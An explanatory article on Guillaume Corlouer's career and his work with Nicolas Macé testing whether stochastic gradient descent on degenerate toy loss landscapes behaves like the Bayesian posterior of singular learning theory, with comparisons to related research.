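# Guillaume Corlouer on singular learning theory and developmental interpretability

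## Who Guillaume Corlouer is and the theory he set out to test

Guillaume Corlouer trained as a mathematician and neuroscientist and has worked on AI safety since the early 2020s. His main contribution to singular learning theory (SLT) is a set of small experiments he ran with Nicolas Macé. SLT is Sumio Watanabe's theory of Bayesian learning in models where many parameter settings give the same predictions, as happens in neural networks. Some AI safety researchers hope SLT can help them explain how a network's internal structure forms in stages during training. They call this research programme developmental interpretability.

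That plan has an obvious gap, because engineers train large networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) rather than Bayesian learning. SGD repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the error on a small random batch of data. In *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD*, Corlouer and Macé (2024) used models small enough to draw on paper to study whether a theory about Bayesian learning is much use for understanding SGD.

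### From algebraic geometry to AI safety

Corlouer earned a master's degree in theoretical physics from the École Normale Supérieure and Paris-Saclay in 2014 and another in mathematics from Paris-Saclay in 2016. He began doctoral research in algebraic geometry and representation theory at Orsay but stopped after less than two years, and in 2018 he moved to the University of Sussex to study the brain. In his thesis, supervised by Lionel Barnett and Anil Seth, he estimated how information flows between regions of the human cortex while people look at pictures. Algebraic geometry was useful background because Watanabe's proofs rest on one of its theorems, the resolution of singularities.

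He came to AI alignment in August 2019 through a summer programme for mathematicians at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an alignment nonprofit. He and T. Cook later built a mathematical model of when philanthropists should spend their money on AI safety. In 2023 he joined a team that trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to solve mazes and found linearly structured representations of the mazes inside them. He was also on a team that placed second in a hackathon and identified a circuit that GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, uses to predict gendered pronouns. He and A.-K. Dombrowski studied whether measures from information theory can reveal that a language model is lying.

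Corlouer's work on SLT began at PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems), an initiative that brings people who study natural intelligence into AI safety. Its 2023 fellowship ran from June to September and took 18 fellows, most of them late-stage doctoral students or postdocs. *Retrospective*, by the two organisers, Nora and Dusan, lists his project as "Exploring stochastic gradient descent on singular model" and quotes from its abstract. Corlouer took models with one or two parameters, drew normally distributed data for them, and simulated many SGD runs to see where they ended up. Some runs agreed with SLT by escaping from a regular region, where the error curves upward in every direction, into a singular one, where it is flat in some direction. Others seemed to get stuck in a singular region, which appeared to be in tension with the theory. Singular regions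 also changed how fast SGD converged, and seemed to make a later escape much less likely.

*Degeneracies are sticky for SGD*, posted on the AI Alignment Forum on 16 June 2024, takes up that tension. Corlouer was a research affiliate at PIBBSS from January to July 2024 and continued the project there, now with Macé, who works at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group in London. The post keeps the one- and two-parameter models and suggests that SGD sticks because, in these models, its randomness dies away along the flat directions.

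Corlouer then worked on a model for choosing between interventions against catastrophic AI risk under deep uncertainty, as a summer fellow at the Center on Long-Term Risk from July to September 2024. On his undated homepage, he lists singular learning theory as previous work and multivariate information theory, applied to interpreting neural networks, as his current interest.

Corlouer's comments on the Effective Altruism Forum also address the fellowship's problem of how to act when nobody can foresee the consequences. In *Rethinking the Value of Working on AI Safety*, Johan had argued that the value of such work is unknown, since its long-run effects are hard to predict and moral theories disagree about them. Corlouer replied that whether an outcome is good despite this uncertainty is a separate question from whether anyone knows an action that reliably leads to it. He thought preventing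 extinction in the near term did fairly well on the first question, because it is good for people alive today whatever happens later, but he was unsure that AI safety has any robustly good interventions. He suggested that building capacity to act later might qualify if it carries little risk of backfiring, though when Johan pressed him he said it was an open question which kinds of capacity meet that condition. In older comments he had been bolder, proposing an alignment institute on the scale of the Manhattan Project. In January 2025 he applied the same test to *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* (Barnett, 2025), arguing that granting AIs autonomy could go badly if they turn out not to be conscious. His most recent comment is on *Bracketing cluelessness*, in which Clifton (2025) proposes that altruists decide only on the basis of effects they are not clueless about, a theory Macé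 helped to develop. Corlouer called it "the most interesting recent idea in altruistic decision-making" but objected that people who follow it may never learn about the matters they set aside, and so lose influence to people who are willing to guess.

### One landscape, two ways of learning

A model in this setting is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters, written together as w. Given an input x, it outputs a prediction, and the loss measures how far that prediction is from the right answer. Corlouer and Macé use half the squared difference. The expected loss l(w) is the average loss over all the data the model could be given, so it depends only on the parameters. Its graph is a curve if there is one parameter and a surface with hills and valleys if there are two. Researchers call this surface a loss landscape, even for large networks, where it has billions of dimensions and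 can't be pictured.

A critical point is a place where the slope of this landscape is zero, such as the bottom of a valley or a mountain pass. The shape of the ground around it depends first on its curvature, given by the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Each eigenvalue of the Hessian is the curvature in one direction. The ground rises in that direction if the eigenvalue is positive and falls if it is negative. If an eigenvalue is zero, both the direction and the critical point are called degenerate.

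Textbook statistics mostly avoids this case by assuming a single best parameter setting, with the loss curving up on all sides. In large neural networks, however, the eigenvalues around critical points cluster near zero, with a long tail of positive values and a short one of negative values. So the degenerate case, which looks like a curiosity in one dimension, is normal in deep learning.

SGD moves across the landscape step by step. At each step it draws a batch of examples, computes the slope of the loss on that batch, and moves the parameters a little way downhill. As an equation, the change in w is

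Δw = −η∇l(w) + ηξ(w).

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step, and ∇l(w) is the slope of the expected loss. The last term contains the SGD noise ξ(w), the difference between that slope and the slope on the batch. The noise averages to zero, but a run at a critical point, where ∇l(w) is zero, can leave only if the noise pushes it off.

A Bayesian learner starts from a prior, a probability distribution over all parameter settings, and multiplies each setting's probability by the likelihood of the observed data under that setting. Rescaling the results so that they total one gives the posterior. For squared loss with normally distributed errors, n examples multiply a setting's weight by roughly e^(−n·l(w)), up to a constant. The learner weights all settings at once instead of moving between them in steps, regardless of the distance or any regions of high loss between them.

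A single SGD run ends at one point, but thousands of runs from random starting points produce a distribution of endpoints. In *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD*, Corlouer and Macé compare this distribution, after some number of steps, with the Bayesian posterior. The random starting point plays the role of the prior, and the loss summed over the batches plays the role of the (negative log) likelihood.

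### Measuring how flat a minimum is

The Hessian can detect that a direction is flat, but it cannot tell how flat. Take three one-parameter losses, w², w⁴ and w⁶, each with its minimum at w = 0. The second derivative at the minimum is 2 for the first and 0 for both of the others, although w⁶ is visibly the flatter of the two. SLT uses a finer measure. Fix a tolerance ε and ask how much of the parameter space has a loss within ε of the minimum. Then shrink ε and watch how fast that volume shrinks. For small ε it follows the law

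V(ε) ∝ ε^λ (−log ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient. A small λ means that the volume shrinks slowly as the tolerance tightens, so the basin is broad and the minimum is very degenerate. The volume is easy to calculate for the three losses, because w² < ε whenever w lies within √ε of zero, and the other two use a fourth or sixth root instead.

| Loss | Curvature at 0 | Half-width at ε = 0.0001 | Half-width at ε = 0.00000001 | λ |
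|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 2 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 1/2 |
| w⁴ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1/4 |
| w⁶ | 0 | about 0.215 | about 0.046 | 1/6 |

At the looser tolerance the w⁶ basin is already some twenty times as wide as the w² basin. At the tighter one it is more than four hundred times as wide. (The shorthand formula for λ in the 2024 post gives values twice as large as these, which does not match the volume law in the same post. The doubling leaves the order of the minima alone, and the order is what the experiments need.)

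In a regular model with d parameters, where the loss curves up in every direction, λ equals d/2. A region of a network with λ = 5 can therefore be treated, for Bayesian purposes, like a regular model with ten parameters, even if the network has millions.

The multiplicity m is a whole number that matters when two minima have the same λ. For example, take the losses w₁² and w₁²w₂² on the square where both parameters run from −1 to 1. The first loss is zero along one line and the second along two crossing lines, but both have λ = 1/2. The low-loss region widens near the crossing, which adds a logarithmic factor to its volume, so m is 1 for the first loss and 2 for the second. Parameters with a loss of at most 0.0001 fill 1% of the square for the first loss and about 5.6% for the second.

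### Fit against volume

Volume matters to a Bayesian learner because the posterior probability of a region is a sum over all the settings in it. Suppose the best setting in some region has loss L. After n examples, each setting in the region carries a weight of about e^(−nL), cut down further by however much its own loss exceeds L. Once that excess is well above 1/n the weight is negligible. What remains is the volume of settings within about 1/n of the best, and by the volume law this is proportional to n^(−λ), if m is 1. The region's total weight is then about e^(−nL) · n^(−λ). Taking the negative logarithm gives its free energy:

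F ≈ nL + λ log n.

The region with the lowest free energy holds the most posterior probability. The first term punishes bad fit and grows in proportion to the data. The second punishes a high λ, and it grows far more slowly. (With m above 1 there is a further correction of −(m−1) log log n, which is smaller still.)

In an invented example of this trade-off, a sharp region has a loss of 0.50 and λ = 5, while a broad region fits slightly worse, with a loss of 0.51, but has λ = 2.

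| Examples n | Free energy, sharp region | Free energy, broad region | Posterior odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 73.0 | 60.2 | about 368,000 to 1 for the broad region |
| 1,000 | 534.5 | 523.8 | about 45,000 to 1 for the broad region |
| 10,000 | 5,046.1 | 5,118.4 | overwhelming for the sharp region |

The posterior switches regions at about 2,300 examples. Below that number, almost all of the posterior is in the region that fits worse, and not far above it, almost all is in the region that fits better. The loss landscape stays the same, but there is now enough data for a difference of 0.01 in the loss to outweigh a large difference in volume.

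When two minima fit equally well, the nL terms cancel and only λ determines which one the posterior favours. In Corlouer and Macé's landscapes, all the competing minima have zero loss, so SLT predicts that the posterior ends up around the most degenerate one. This may take many examples. Between a minimum shaped like w² and another shaped like w⁴, the odds in favour of the flatter one grow only as the fourth root of n, reaching about 10 to 1 after 10,000 examples and 100 to 1 after 100 million.

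The posterior has the same mathematical form as a physical system at temperature T, which occupies a state of energy E with a probability proportional to e^(−E/T). In the posterior weight e^(−n·l(w)), the loss is the energy and 1/n is the temperature, so more data means a colder system. Entropy is the logarithm of the number of available states, which here is the logarithm of the surviving volume, about −λ log n. Dividing the free energy by n gives L + (λ log n)/n, which is energy minus temperature times entropy, the usual free energy in physics. Water freezes because ice has lower energy while liquid water has many more possible arrangements, and below a certain temperature the difference in energy outweighs the effect of entropy. The switch at 2,300 examples is a freezing point in the same sense. Corlouer and Macé also use the vocabulary of physics, calling the expected loss the potential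 and the posterior after a great deal of data the posterior at low temperature.

Watanabe also related λ to how well a Bayesian learner predicts unseen data, which is why λ interests people outside statistics. The expected error on the next example equals the expected increase in free energy from adding that example. Going from n to n + 1 examples adds L to the first term of the free energy and about λ/n to the second, so the error is about L + λ/n. If two minima have the same loss, the one with the lower λ therefore generalizes better. At 1,000 examples, the excess error, λ/n, is 0.005 for λ = 5 and 0.002 for λ = 2.

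But the result is about a learner that averages its predictions over the whole posterior, whereas a network trained by SGD is a single point. SGD also doesn't depend directly on volume. Each step follows the slope of the loss on one batch at the run's current position, so a broader basin elsewhere has no influence unless the run can reach it. Corlouer and Macé tested the hypothesis that, given enough noisy steps, the end points of SGD runs are nevertheless distributed like the low-temperature posterior.

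## What Corlouer and Macé found about gradient descent on flat landscapes

All four experiments in *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD* use the same kind of model. It multiplies the input x by a single number Q(w), so its prediction is f(w, x) = Q(w)x, where Q is a polynomial in one or two parameters. The inputs are random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. So are the correct outputs y, which have nothing to do with x. The model can therefore do no better than predict zero every time, which it does wherever Q(w) = 0. (Adding a real linear trend to the outputs would only shift Q by a constant.)

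If the loss is half the squared error, its expected value is ½Q² + ½. The second ½ comes from the randomness in y, which no model can predict. Corlouer and Macé dropped the constants and wrote l(w) = Q(w)². They could place minima of any flatness anywhere by choosing Q, and they built four landscapes.

| Loss | Less degenerate minimum | More degenerate minimum | Posterior odds for the more degenerate one grow like |
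|---|---|---|---|
| (w + w₀)²(w − w₀)⁴ | w = −w₀, λ = 1/2 | w = w₀, λ = 1/4 | n^(1/4) |
| (w₁² + w₂²)²w₁² | the line w₁ = 0, λ = 1/2 | the origin, λ = 1/3 | n^(1/6) |
| (w − w₀)⁶(w + w₀)⁴ | w = −w₀, λ = 1/4 | w = w₀, λ = 1/6 | n^(1/12) |
| (w₁² + w₂²)²w₁⁴ | the line w₁ = 0, λ = 1/4, m = 1 | the origin, λ = 1/4, m = 2 | log n |

The table gives the standard values of λ. Corlouer and Macé's shorthand formula assumes that the loss near a minimum is a product of powers of the coordinates. This isn't true at the origin of the two-dimensional landscapes, but scaling gives λ there. Halving both coordinates divides the loss (w₁² + w₂²)²w₁² by 2⁶ and areas by 2², so the area around the origin where the loss is below ε shrinks like ε^(2/6), and λ is 1/3. For the last landscape, the same argument gives 2/8, which equals the λ of the line. This tie is important for interpreting the fourth experiment.

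### Escape from a sharp minimum

On the first landscape, Corlouer and Macé started 10,000 runs at random points between the two minima, with w₀ = 1.8, a learning rate η of 0.01 and batches of B = 20 examples. The ridge between the minima is at −w₀/3, so about a third of the runs began on the side of the sharp minimum. Almost all of these crossed to the flat minimum within 500 steps, and the fraction that had not yet crossed fell exponentially.

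The posterior also favours the flat minimum, by roughly 60 to 1 after 10,000 examples (the number in 500 batches of 20). The two distributions have different shapes, but this is qualitatively the behaviour SLT predicts.

Corlouer and Macé suggest that a run escapes when a rare batch moves it far from the minimum, to a point where the loss is so steep that the next step can carry it over the ridge. If these events are independent, each remaining run has the same chance of escaping at every step, which produces the exponential decay.

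They then varied the learning rate, w₀ and batch size. Runs escaped only when the learning rate was above about 0.007 and w₀ was above about 1.6. Raising w₀ makes the minimum sharper but also makes the ridge higher. Between w₀ = 1.6 and w₀ = 1.8, the curvature at the minimum rises by 60% and the height of the ridge doubles, from about 24 to about 48, yet the runs escaped more easily. Batch size had only a small effect.

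A likely reason is that the steps were nearly too large, or actually too large, for the sharp minimum. In a valley with constant curvature c, a step of plain gradient descent multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηc. When ηc exceeds 2, each step lands further up the opposite side than the last one, and the run diverges. At w = −w₀ the slope of Q is 4w₀², so the loss ½Q² has curvature (4w₀²)². At the settings of the experiment,

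ηc = 0.01 × (4 × 1.8²)² ≈ 1.7.

That is already close to 2, and the true figure may be twice as high, because the gradient formula in the post is double the gradient of half the squared error. If the simulations used that formula, ηc was about 3.4. It would then reach 2 at w₀ ≈ 1.58 when η is 0.01, and at η ≈ 0.006 when w₀ is 1.8. Both figures are close to the reported thresholds, assuming Corlouer and Macé varied one setting at a time from the same starting values. So overshooting probably accounts for much of what they observed. The condition for overshooting doesn't depend on the height of the ridge, which would explain why the height mattered so little.

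Overshooting can also explain why batch size has only a weak effect. The curvature varies slightly between batches, which in this model lowers the limit on ηc from 2 to 2/(1 + 2/B), or 1.82 for batches of 20 and 1.96 for batches of 100. *Exact Mean Square Linear Stability Analysis for SGD* (2023) reports a similar pattern in training experiments, where the threshold for SGD is almost the same as for plain gradient descent with batches of about 32 or more. Corlouer and Macé themselves attribute the weak effect to the noise shrinking only with the square root of the batch size.

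Even where noise alone drives the escape, the height of the ridge may well matter less than one would guess. For squared-error losses, Mori, Ziyin and colleagues (2021), in *Power-law escape rate of SGD*, derived an escape rate that depends on the logarithm of the ratio between the loss at the pass and the loss at the minimum. With the unpredictable ½ included in both losses, raising w₀ from 1.6 to 1.8 adds only about 0.7 to that logarithm.

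The agreement with SLT in this experiment is therefore partly a coincidence. The posterior puts more probability near the flat minimum because there is more volume around it, and no learning rate is involved. The SGD runs left the sharp minimum because it was too sharp for their step size, and below the threshold they stayed there. Large steps aren't unusual, however. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) found that when neural networks train on all their data at once, the curvature tends to rise until ηc is about 2 and then hover around that level.

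### Why the noise disappears

The other three experiments depend on how SGD noise behaves near a minimum. In these models the slope of the loss on a batch is

∇l_b(w) = −z∇Q(w), where z is the average of x(y − Qx) over the batch.

All the randomness from the batch is in the number z, and ∇Q, the gradient of Q, depends only on the parameters. The choice of examples can therefore move the parameters only forwards or backwards along ∇Q.

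The covariance matrix Σ of the noise is therefore the variance of z times ∇Q∇Qᵀ, the matrix of products of the components of ∇Q. Write v_x and v_y for the mean squares of x and y. The variance of xy is v_x v_y, because x and y are independent. The variance of Qx² is 2v_x²Q², because x is normally distributed. The two terms are uncorrelated, and averaging over B examples divides their variance by B, so

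Σ = (1/B) v_x (v_y + 2v_xQ²) ∇Q∇Qᵀ.

At a minimum with Q = 0, the slope of the expected loss is zero, but the slope on an individual batch may not be. If ∇Q is not zero there, the batch slope is −∇Q times the average of xy over the batch, which is practically never exactly zero, so the next batch pushes the run off the minimum. If ∇Q is also zero, the slope is zero on every batch, and a run that reaches such a point stays there permanently, whatever its step size.

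Corlouer and Macé connect this to curvature. The Hessian of the expected loss ½v_xQ² is

H = v_x(∇Q∇Qᵀ + Q∇²Q),

where ∇²Q is the matrix of second derivatives of Q. At a minimum with Q = 0 the last term drops out, leaving Σ = (v_y/B)H exactly. A direction without curvature is then also a direction without noise, and this is what they mean by calling degenerate directions sticky.

The exact result doesn't depend on their choice of polynomials. *Stochastic learning flow* (2026) derives the same proportionality from the Fisher identity, a standard result in statistics. It holds for any model whose loss is a negative log likelihood, as long as the model's predicted distribution matches the data. These small models meet that condition at Q = 0 because they correctly model y as pure noise.

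In their appendix, Corlouer and Macé extend the proportionality to the whole neighbourhood of a minimum. This is correct to leading order with one parameter, but only a rough approximation with two. Σ has rank one, so the noise acts along a single line, whereas the Hessian near a minimum generally has curvature in two directions. Just off the line w₁ = 0 in the fourth landscape, the Hessian also has a negative eigenvalue, which a covariance matrix cannot have. The argument about stickiness still holds, because it depends only on the noise fading as ∇Q does.

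### A valley with a way out

In the second landscape, (w₁² + w₂²)²w₁², the loss is zero everywhere on the line w₁ = 0. Away from the origin, the loss curves upward on both sides of this line, as in an ordinary valley. The line itself is flat, so one might expect a run to stop anywhere on it. SLT predicts that the posterior first spreads along the line and then concentrates at the origin as the amount of data grows.

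Corlouer and Macé started 1,000 runs on the line and followed them for 5,000 steps. The runs drifted towards the origin without reaching it. On the line, ∇Q points sideways and has length w₂², so every batch moves the run a little off the line. The slope of the loss there mostly pushes the run back, but also pushes it slightly along the line towards the origin. Over many batches, the run follows a zigzag path. The runs slowed sharply as they neared the origin, where both the slope and the noise fade.

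The process is slow. In a rough calculation, the sideways noise keeps w₁² at about η/(2B) on average, and the pull along the valley is proportional to w₁², so a run at distance r from the origin moves about (η²/B)r³ closer per step. With η = 0.01 and B = 20, going from a distance of 1 to 0.1 takes about 10 million steps, or 2.5 million with the doubled gradient. If the prior is uniform on a disc of radius 1, the posterior needs about 3 million examples to put half its probability within 0.1 of the origin.

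Corlouer and Macé conjecture that both distributions concentrate entirely at the origin as training time goes to infinity. The drift estimate is consistent with this, but the distributions differ at any realistic training length, as they did in the experiment.

### Where SGD gets stuck

The third experiment returns to one parameter, with the loss (w − w₀)⁶(w + w₀)⁴. Both minima are degenerate, and SLT favours the flatter one, at w₀. Every run that started on the side of −w₀ stayed there throughout the simulation. Adding momentum, which carries over part of each step into the next, did not change this. More runs finished at the flatter minimum than at the other, but only because its basin is wider and more of them started in it.

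Runs could escape the sharp minimum of the first landscape by overshooting or through noise. Here, however, the curvature at −w₀ is zero, so a run close to it doesn't overshoot at any ordinary learning rate, and the noise shrinks to zero as the run approaches. Corlouer and Macé note that a long enough series of unusual batches could in theory still push a run over the ridge, but they never saw this happen.

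This is their clearest case against the hypothesis that SGD runs end up distributed like the posterior. The two minima differ in λ, 1/6 against 1/4, so the posterior probability of the minimum where the runs are stuck must eventually go to zero. But it falls very slowly. With w₀ = 1, the odds against that minimum are only about 4 to 1 after 10,000 examples, and multiplying them by ten takes a trillion times as much data. A ridge also separates the two minima, and a method that moves in small steps can get stuck behind a ridge for reasons unrelated to SLT.

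The fourth landscape, (w₁² + w₂²)²w₁⁴, lacks the ridge. It again has a line of zero loss leading to the origin, but the sides of the valley are flat to second order too, so the line is degenerate in both directions. Corlouer and Macé ran 1,000 trajectories with η = 0.01 and B = 20. After 5,000 steps, the trajectories were still spread along the whole line, while the posterior for 5,000 examples was more concentrated around the origin. They put particular weight on this result because SGD had stopped short of the most degenerate point even though no barrier blocked its path.

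According to the caption of their figure, though, these runs started on the line itself. Q and ∇Q are both zero there, so every batch gradient is zero and the runs could not have moved. A separate test with momentum is informative because its runs started away from the line. They approached the line and then stopped, and their distance from the origin stayed constant.

Noise plays a smaller part in that outcome than the title of the post suggests. Near the line, a small step along ∇Q leaves w₂² − w₁² almost unchanged, and in these models both the slope and the noise point along ∇Q. A run that starts at w₁ = 0.1 and w₂ = 1 therefore slides to about w₂ = 0.995 and stays there, since SGD has no noise here that could move it along the valley. Gradient descent without noise would do much the same.

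The comparison with the posterior is also weaker than it looks. Corlouer and Macé write that the origin has a "higher local learning coefficient" than the line, but this reverses their own convention, in which a more degenerate point has a lower λ. λ is 1/4 at both, and only the multiplicity m differs. By the scaling law in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024), the posterior probability near the origin therefore grows only logarithmically relative to that near the line as the number of examples increases. With a uniform prior on a disc of radius 1, about 3% of the posterior probability is within 0.1 of the origin after 5,000 examples. It takes about 20 trillion examples for half of it to be that close, compared with 3 million in the second landscape. SLT does predict a different end state from the one SGD reached, but at any practical amount of data the posterior is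 also spread along the valley.

The two kinds of learning still differ because of the shape of the noise. Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, studied a process that moves downhill with noise that is equally strong in all directions and doesn't fade on flat ground. One of his examples is the loss x₁⁴x₂⁴, whose zero set is two crossing lines. It has the same λ and m as Corlouer and Macé's fourth landscape, both on the lines and at the origin. Larsson argues heuristically that, as the learning rate goes to zero, the process wanders along a line until it hits the crossing point and is trapped there. So a tie in λ need not keep a noisy process from reaching the most degenerate point, provided the noise can move it along the line.

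### The limits of the toy models

Corlouer and Macé acknowledge that landscapes with one or two parameters are very remote from those of neural networks. They chose these simple landscapes to build intuition and to study degenerate directions in detail. SGD got completely stuck when all directions were flat at once. A large network has a huge number of directions at any point, and how often all of them are flat at once can't be determined from the small models.

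Their models are also linear in the data, whereas networks commonly use nonlinear functions such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Corlouer and Macé didn't know under what conditions the noise stays proportional to the Hessian in nonlinear models. They thought their observations would plausibly generalize, because earlier work had found the proportionality under assumptions that rested partly on numerical evidence. *Stochastic Thermodynamics of Score Matching in Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that researchers had shown a positive correlation between noise and curvature only in simple architectures. It derives one that holds for any architecture in diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step. A positive correlation is weaker than proportionality, and it doesn't guarantee that the noise vanishes where the curvature does.

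The experiments used data drawn independently from a normal distribution, unlike real training data. Corlouer and Macé also point out that developers don't usually train large language models to convergence, and that the critical points of these models tend to be saddle points, where the loss still decreases in some direction. All four experiments instead study what happens at minima.

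## Whether gradient descent ends up where Bayesian learning would

Results from four small landscapes cannot show what SGD does in a network with millions of parameters. Some other researchers treat SGD as a rough Bayesian sampler, in which case SLT should predict what training finds. Others think SGD samples a distorted posterior that also depends on which regions a run can reach. Corlouer and Macé's results support another view, that flat regions matter because SGD gets trapped in them, whether or not the posterior favours them.

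### SGD as a Bayesian sampler

SGD with a constant learning rate moves toward a minimum and then keeps bouncing around near it, so its positions form a stationary distribution. In *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017) worked out how to tune SGD to bring this distribution close to the posterior.

Their analysis makes four assumptions. The noise is normally distributed, its covariance C is the same everywhere near the minimum, the steps are small enough to treat time as continuous, and the loss is a quadratic bowl that curves upward in every direction. SGD then behaves like a weight on a spring under random knocks. Its steady distribution is normal, with a covariance S that satisfies

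SH + HS = (η/B)C,

where H is the Hessian, η the learning rate and B the batch size. The posterior after n examples is also normal, with covariance H⁻¹/n. In tests on linear and logistic regression, a well-chosen learning rate brought the two close together.

Corlouer and Macé cite this result but call its assumptions restrictive, and the noise in their own models shows why. At their minima C equals H, so the equation gives the same spread in every direction, whereas the posterior spreads further in flatter directions. If the curvature is 1 in one direction and 0.01 in another, then after 1,000 examples the posterior has standard deviations of about 0.03 and 0.32, while SGD at the recommended learning rate has 0.045 in both.

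Mandt and colleagues can correct this by multiplying each step by a matrix proportional to the inverse of C, which makes the match exact under their assumptions. But C has no inverse if the noise is zero in some direction, so they assume there is some noise in every direction, and suggest adding a little artificial noise in all directions if there isn't. The added noise would also remove the stickiness that Corlouer and Macé observed.

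The analysis covers only one minimum at a time. Mandt and colleagues point out that the time a run needs to escape a minimum typically grows exponentially with the height of the barrier. SLT's most useful predictions compare different minima, so a good match within one basin does not test them.

Some recent work on SLT still cites Mandt and colleagues but relies less on their result. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, studied grokking, in which a network fits its training data early, then much later abruptly starts to generalize. They use λ to rank the basins that fit the data, and treat when the network moves between basins as a separate question about training dynamics. In networks that learned addition modulo a prime, the estimated λ tracked the onset of generalization.

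### A posterior limited by what SGD can reach

*Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2026) drops the assumption of a quadratic minimum. In its model, a training run resembles a water molecule seeping through soil, where the pores are the parameter settings with low loss. A randomly moving particle's typical distance from its starting point grows as the square root of time in open water, but more slowly in soil because of dead ends and narrow channels. Network weights often show this slower growth late in training, after a faster early phase.

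The learning coefficient λ describes the volume of the pores. A second number, the spectral dimension d_s, describes how quickly a run explores them: the volume it has visited after time t grows as t^(d_s/2). A known relation for porous media then gives the distance travelled,

R(t) ∝ t^(d_s/2λ).

Hennick and De Baerdemacker average SGD's motion over a length scale ξ to get a diffusion coefficient, D = ξ^(2 − 2λ/d_s). Within a region where λ is roughly constant, the steady distribution of SGD is proportional to e^(−l(w)/D), in suitable units. The posterior weight, leaving out the prior, is e^(−n·l(w)). The two have the same form, but SGD's temperature is D instead of 1/n, and D depends on how easily a run moves through the region. They conclude that SGD concentrates more heavily than the posterior in some areas because it cannot reasonably reach others.

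To test the model, they trained three small language models for another 1,000 steps on the same stories as before. They also fine-tuned three image networks, ending with 2,000 steps of SGD.

| Network | Exponent of t | Fit (r²) | λ | d_s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-1M | 0.33 | 0.98 | 32 | 21.4 |
| TinyLlama-15M | 0.32 | 0.98 | 76.1 | 48.3 |
| TinyStories-33M | 0.49 | 0.98 | 39.3 | 38.7 |
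| ResNet18 | 0.004 | about 1 | 72.1 | 0.57 |
| ResNet34 | 0.004 | about 1 | 73.5 | 0.62 |
| VGG16 | 0.001 | about 1 | 159.7 | 0.14 |

The close fit is weak evidence that λ controls the motion. Hennick and De Baerdemacker calculate d_s from the slope of the distance curve they then fit, so λ cancels out, and a high r² shows only that distance follows a power law. The image networks hardly moved. Their exponent was 0.004, which means the distance grows by 0.3% each time the number of steps doubles.

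Their tests on handwritten digits gave mixed results. Average λ and total distance were strongly correlated, a result that doesn't depend on d_s. But among 50 networks that differed only in their random starts, λ stayed between about 18 and 24 while d_s ranged from −0.3 to 15.5. Networks with almost the same λ therefore moved at very different rates.

They compared SGD with the posterior directly on a toy problem, separating two crescents of points. They trained 500 copies of a small network and grouped the solutions into clusters. To approximate the posterior, they used stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which adds artificial noise of equal strength in every direction to each SGD step. SGD solutions fell into one cluster more often than samples from the posterior did. After they corrected for temperature, the two distributions almost coincided, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence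 of 0.009 (zero is a perfect match).

However, they chose the value of ξ that best matched the theory to the observed SGD solutions. They also started SGLD from solutions that SGD had found, so the test could not reveal regions that the posterior favours but SGD never reaches. SGLD is also an imperfect proxy for the posterior. According to *From Global to Local* (2025), such samplers capture useful local information about a posterior but have no theoretical guarantee of sampling all of it.

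The theory also has a gap at the point that matters most for Corlouer and Macé. Hennick and De Baerdemacker begin with noise proportional to the Hessian, then replace it with noise of equal strength in all directions. They justify this by proving that the difference between the two becomes tiny for small learning rates or large batches. But all the noise shrinks under those conditions, so the difference remains as large relative to the noise as before, and the Hessian-based noise is still zero in the flat directions.

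In a 2024 post, Corlouer and Macé suggested modeling SGD with direction-dependent noise and a Fokker–Planck equation, which describes how a probability distribution spreads over time. Hennick and De Baerdemacker use a variant of that equation, but they don't cite the post, so the resemblance isn't evidence of influence.

### How training gets trapped

Stickiness has a cause that also applies outside Corlouer and Macé's models. A network's loss depends on its parameters only through the function the network computes. If a small move in some direction leaves that function unchanged, it also leaves the loss unchanged on every example, whatever the data. The gradient of every batch's loss is therefore zero in that direction, and so is the SGD noise.

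Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Collapse*, had already described a stronger kind of trap, where the noise pulls SGD in. They studied invariant sets, regions that SGD can never leave once inside, at any learning rate or batch size. For instance, if all the weights into and out of a neuron are zero, they stay zero with most common activation functions. Two neurons in the same layer with identical weights receive identical updates, so they stay identical.

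Near such a set, the noise shrinks in proportion to the distance from it. A run that moves 10% further away and then 10% closer ends up 1% closer than it began, so random steps tend to bring it in. In one dimension, the set attracts runs if

L″ + ½D″ > 0,

where L″ is the curvature of the loss at the set and D″ measures how fast the strength of the noise grows away from it. Since D″ is positive, a set can attract runs even where the loss curves downward, at a saddle or a local maximum. The posterior abandons such points as data accumulates, because better settings lie close by. Noise can therefore draw SGD towards simpler networks at the expense of fit, which SLT would not predict.

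Chen and colleagues found signs of this in two image networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-18. After training, many neurons in the same layer had become nearly identical, and higher learning rates generally left fewer independent neurons. The effect of batch size was less consistent.

Their condition also applies to Corlouer and Macé's third experiment, in which runs stayed at the less flat of two degenerate minima. The curvature there is zero and the variance of the noise grows with the square of the distance from the minimum, so the minimum attracts runs. With w₀ = 1, a learning rate of 0.01 and batches of 20, the noise alone halves a run's typical distance from the minimum about every 1,100 steps, so it probably helped keep the runs there.

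### When noise pulls towards degenerate points

Larsson's conclusion is much closer to SLT, but it concerns a process with equal noise in all directions, as in SGLD. He sorted the points of zero loss by λ and then by multiplicity, and derived a candidate description of how the process moves among them when the learning rate is very small. His results suggest that the process moves to increasingly degenerate points and ends among the most degenerate ones it can reach without leaving the region of zero loss.

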